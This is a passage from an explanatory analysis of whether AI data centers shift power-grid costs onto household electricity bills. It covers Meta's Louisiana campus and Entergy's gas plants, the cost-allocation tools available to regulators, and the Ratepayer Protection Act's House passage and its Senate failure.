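New data centers added an estimated $9.3 billion to capacity costs in this region for 2025 and 2026, raising residential bills in some of the states by $16 to $18, according to Moneywise. That increase is presumably monthly, since $9.3 billion divided among the region's roughly 67 million people is about $140 each a year, and businesses pay a large part of it. This estimate is the best evidence that data centers have already raised household bills, and it does not depend on any company refusing to pay for a power plant.

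Bloomberg's widely cited finding that electricity costs near data centers rose by as much as 267 percent in five years is weaker evidence. That was the largest increase, not a typical one, and it was in wholesale prices, which make up only part of a household's bill. The comparison also starts in 2020, when the pandemic had lowered demand.

Private deals between technology companies and existing power plants can also raise other customers' electricity prices, even if the companies pay the full cost of their own power. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, told Latitude Media that plants with such deals are "basically exiting the market", which leaves less supply for everyone else and raises prices, at least in the short term.

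### What the seven companies would not accept

None of the seven companies accepted responsibility for all the costs that would not exist without its data centers. According to InternetUA, they answered that new plants and power lines could also be useful to other customers.

Suppose a data center needs a $100 million power line today, and the region's other customers would have needed the same line in five years. The data center has only brought the expense forward. At a 7 percent cost of capital, paying for the line five years early costs about $29 million, so charging the data center the full $100 million would be too much, and charging it nothing would be too little.

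It is also hard to tell who benefits from a large grid project. In *Are data centers really paying their share?*, an article about a deal between Google and the utility AES Indiana, Paullin (2026) cites an expert who considers local projects fairly easy to trace to one data center. Regional upgrades are harder to trace because they can serve customers in several jurisdictions.

But a utility can use the same argument to charge the public for almost anything. CEPR, a left-leaning research organization, cites work by Peskoe's initiative at Harvard on dozens of special contracts that "socialize the costs of new power plants and power lines" on the premise that everyone benefits. CEPR was arguing for public ownership of utilities and had reason to choose the worst cases. Still, a company that says a plant will help other customers should be able to say how much, rather than only that it "could"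 help them.

The companies' position is also hard to reconcile with a pledge some of them have signed. In March 2026 President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to keep the cost of data centers' power supply off consumers' bills. Equinix and Digital Realty had joined by July, according to *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026). Trump said bills would fall because data centers would have electricity left over for the grid. The pledge is not binding, however, so a signer can support its aim and still dispute which costs a data center caused.

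### Separate rate classes, minimum payments and exit fees

State commissions have several ways to keep a data center's costs off other customers' bills. One is a separate rate class, which Microsoft, CoreWeave and Equinix support. It lets a commission add up what data centers cost and charge them a different price. The commission still has to decide which plants and lines to count as the data centers' costs, so a separate class does not settle the dispute over shared benefits. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren also pointed out that a rate class alone would not protect residents if a company abandoned its data center.

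A minimum payment requires a company to pay for a set share of the power it reserved, even if its site uses less. If a company reserves 100 megawatts, agrees to pay for at least 80 percent and uses only 50 megawatts, it pays for 80, and other customers may have to cover the remaining 20. The minimum payment also protects other customers only until the contract ends. If a utility recovers the cost of a plant over 30 years but has a 15-year contract with the data center, it still has half the cost to recover when the contract ends.

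Exit fees apply when a customer leaves early. In the example above, $400 million of the $600 million project would be unpaid after 10 years. An exit fee of $150 million would leave other customers to pay the remaining $250 million, unless the utility found another use for the plant. It might well find one in a growing region, but this would be harder if the AI boom had ended and many data centers were closing at once.

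An exit fee is also worth little if the customer can't pay it. A utility can ask for a deposit or other security before it starts building, or for a guarantee from the parent company when it signs with a subsidiary, as Entergy did with Meta's Laidley LLC. Security matters even more when the customer is a young AI company or a developer with no tenant yet.

These terms could cover most of the cost of a plant built for one site if they were used together and set high enough. None of them would stop a data center from raising the market price of electricity or natural gas.

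### Meta's campus in Louisiana

Meta's 4,500-megawatt campus in Richland Parish is the investigators' main example. Entergy has separate plans to buy an existing power plant and to build ten new ones, and both could affect other customers' bills.

The estimate of $8 to $13 a month on the average customer's bill, or $96 to $156 a year, covers only the purchase. Analysts attribute the deal mainly to Meta's project, but Meta denies responsibility for the cost.

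How much of the cost Meta caused depends on what Entergy would have done without Meta. A utility can have other reasons to buy a plant, such as replacing an old one or serving new factories. If Entergy would have bought this plant anyway, Meta caused none of the cost. If Entergy would have waited ten years, Meta is responsible for the cost of buying early. The analysts' view makes Meta's denial hard to accept in full, but it does not prove that Meta caused the whole $8 to $13.

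Buying an existing plant also adds no electricity to the region. It gives Entergy control of power that other buyers could have used, so people who are not Entergy customers may pay some of the cost through their own bills.

The new gas plants are a much larger commitment. Louisiana's Public Service Commission approved three in 2025, and Entergy applied in April 2026 to build seven more for the campus expansion. Each of the ten plants would have a capacity of 754 megawatts, for a total of 7,540 megawatts, according to *Meta hides data center info as it pushes more risks* (Arbaje, 2026). Arbaje is an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has criticized the plan.

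The total is two-thirds more than the 4,500 megawatts the campus would draw. Utilities normally keep a much smaller reserve for breakdowns and maintenance. Either the campus will eventually need more power than the investigators assumed, or the plants will have some left over for other customers.

Meta and Entergy say that the data center needs all ten plants, so Meta would have trouble using the second possibility to avoid the cost. If it does need them all, the plants are but-for costs almost by definition, and the companies' general argument about shared benefits does not apply well. Who pays depends on whether Meta's contracts cover the plants for as long as Entergy's customers would be paying for them. Meta's original contract with Entergy was for 15 years, about half the life of a typical gas plant.

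Entergy has to convince the commission that the seven plants are in the public interest, and it claims that the data center will benefit existing customers. They could benefit if Meta pays more than its share of the utility's fixed costs, as in the first row of the table above. Arbaje argues that the details of the proposal do not support Entergy's claim.

IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (30 November 2026) lists costs and risks beyond the cost of the plants. The plan would probably require new transmission lines and gas pipelines. Ten more gas plants would also make the region more dependent on gas, and their demand could raise gas prices for everyone. If Meta needed less power than it expects, Entergy's customers could be left paying for underused plants.

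IEEFA, a research institute that favors a move away from fossil fuels, concludes from this that data centers "are not paying their own way". That conclusion is too strong, since most of its points are about what could happen rather than what customers have already paid. The risk of higher gas prices is the hardest to dismiss, because it would remain even if Meta paid the full cost of all ten plants.

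Critics have had trouble testing Entergy's claim because Meta has resisted giving them information. A judge in the commission's proceedings ruled more than once that Meta had to provide more. In August 2026 the commission overrode the judge and canceled a subpoena that would have forced Meta to comply. The commissioners will therefore have less evidence when they make their final decision on the seven plants, which is due on 16 December.

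### Evidence that data centers can lower bills

Technology companies say that their projects cover their full costs and can even reduce average rates, according to Particle News' *AI Data Centers Face Intensifying Scrutiny Over Power Costs*. Amazon commissioned a study from the consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics (E3), which concluded in 2025 that the Amazon data centers it examined paid their utilities enough to cover the cost of serving them and could bring in a surplus.

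Amazon paid for the study, which is a reason to check its assumptions but not to ignore it. The result depends on which costs the consultants assigned to the data centers. If they counted a new regional power line as a benefit to everyone, the data centers would look cheaper to serve than under the senators' but-for principle. Results for a few Amazon sites are also weak evidence about a campus that needs ten power plants.

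Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which is federal, has no such financial interest. Its researchers, working with the consulting firm Brattle, found that states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller increases in average prices, probably because a utility with spare capacity can spread the cost of its existing plants and lines over more sales.

This is good evidence against the claim that growth in demand always raises bills. But the period ended before utilities had paid for most of the plants they are now planning for AI. Once spare capacity runs out, each new data center costs more to serve. In some states, cheap electricity may also have attracted new demand, rather than new demand lowering prices.

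A state's average electricity price can also fall without helping households. If all customers pay 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a new data center then doubles the state's electricity use while paying 7 cents, the average falls to 11 cents, but everyone else still pays 15 cents.

The Berkeley results are consistent with the $9.3 billion estimate for PJM because they cover growth across many states that mostly had spare capacity, while PJM was running short of it. Neuman (2026), in *AI data centers*, an NPR story from October, reports that it is difficult to work out how much residential customers gain from data centers and how much they pay. Both amounts depend on how much spare capacity the customers' own utility has and what its contracts require, so a national figure would be of little use to them.

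### The Ratepayer Protection Act

In September 2026, Congress came close to endorsing something much like the senators' but-for principle. The Ratepayer Protection Act would add a standard for large electricity users to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978. Under the standard, a utility's rates or contracts would have to recover the "full, incremental cost" of upgrades from the customer that needs them, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*.

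The office of Rep. Gabe Evans, the Colorado Republican who sponsored the House bill, says the standard applies to new customers that need 100 megawatts or more. Equinix's American colocation sites would be too small to be covered, because none is above 35 megawatts.

The Senate version, which Jon Husted of Ohio introduced, covers power plants as well as lines. According to PolicyRisk's *Ratepayer Protection Act*, customers would owe the full cost even if they ended their contracts, and would have to provide financial security before the utility began work. Those terms would close most of the gaps that a separate rate class leaves.

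But no state would have to adopt them. State regulators would only have to start considering the standard within one year and finish within two. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way, because more states are adopting special rates for large users (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

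The House committee approved the bill unanimously, but late changes drew opposition from the data center industry, according to *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026). An optional standard can still matter because it gives consumer advocates in every state a federal text to cite.

The House passed the bill 417 to 3 on 16 September. The next day Husted asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected because the standard would be voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). Heinrich then sought consent for his own bill, which would make large users pay for the grid infrastructure they need. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected.

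On 30 September the Senate voted 57 to 43 in favor of taking up the House bill, three votes short of the 60 needed. (InternetUA reverses the totals, reporting 57 votes against.) The bill's supporters needed at least seven Democrats. Four voted in favor, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026): Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. The rest of the Democratic caucus voted against it, including Warren, Blumenthal and Van Hollen.

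Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless" and said Democrats wanted to make payment mandatory. Heinrich's bill would have the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, write binding rules.

The election also mattered. Husted was in a close race in Ohio, where his opponent's advertisements called him the "face of data centers". Passing the bill could have helped him, as Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026) points out. Republicans, who had an obvious interest in holding the vote just before senators left to campaign, accused the Democrats of denying them a victory.

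Both explanations are probably true. The objection had merit, because the bill would not have forced any company to pay. But the bill would not have stopped states from setting stricter rules, and by blocking it the three senators gave up a federal standard. Eight days later, they criticized the companies for rejecting a similar one.
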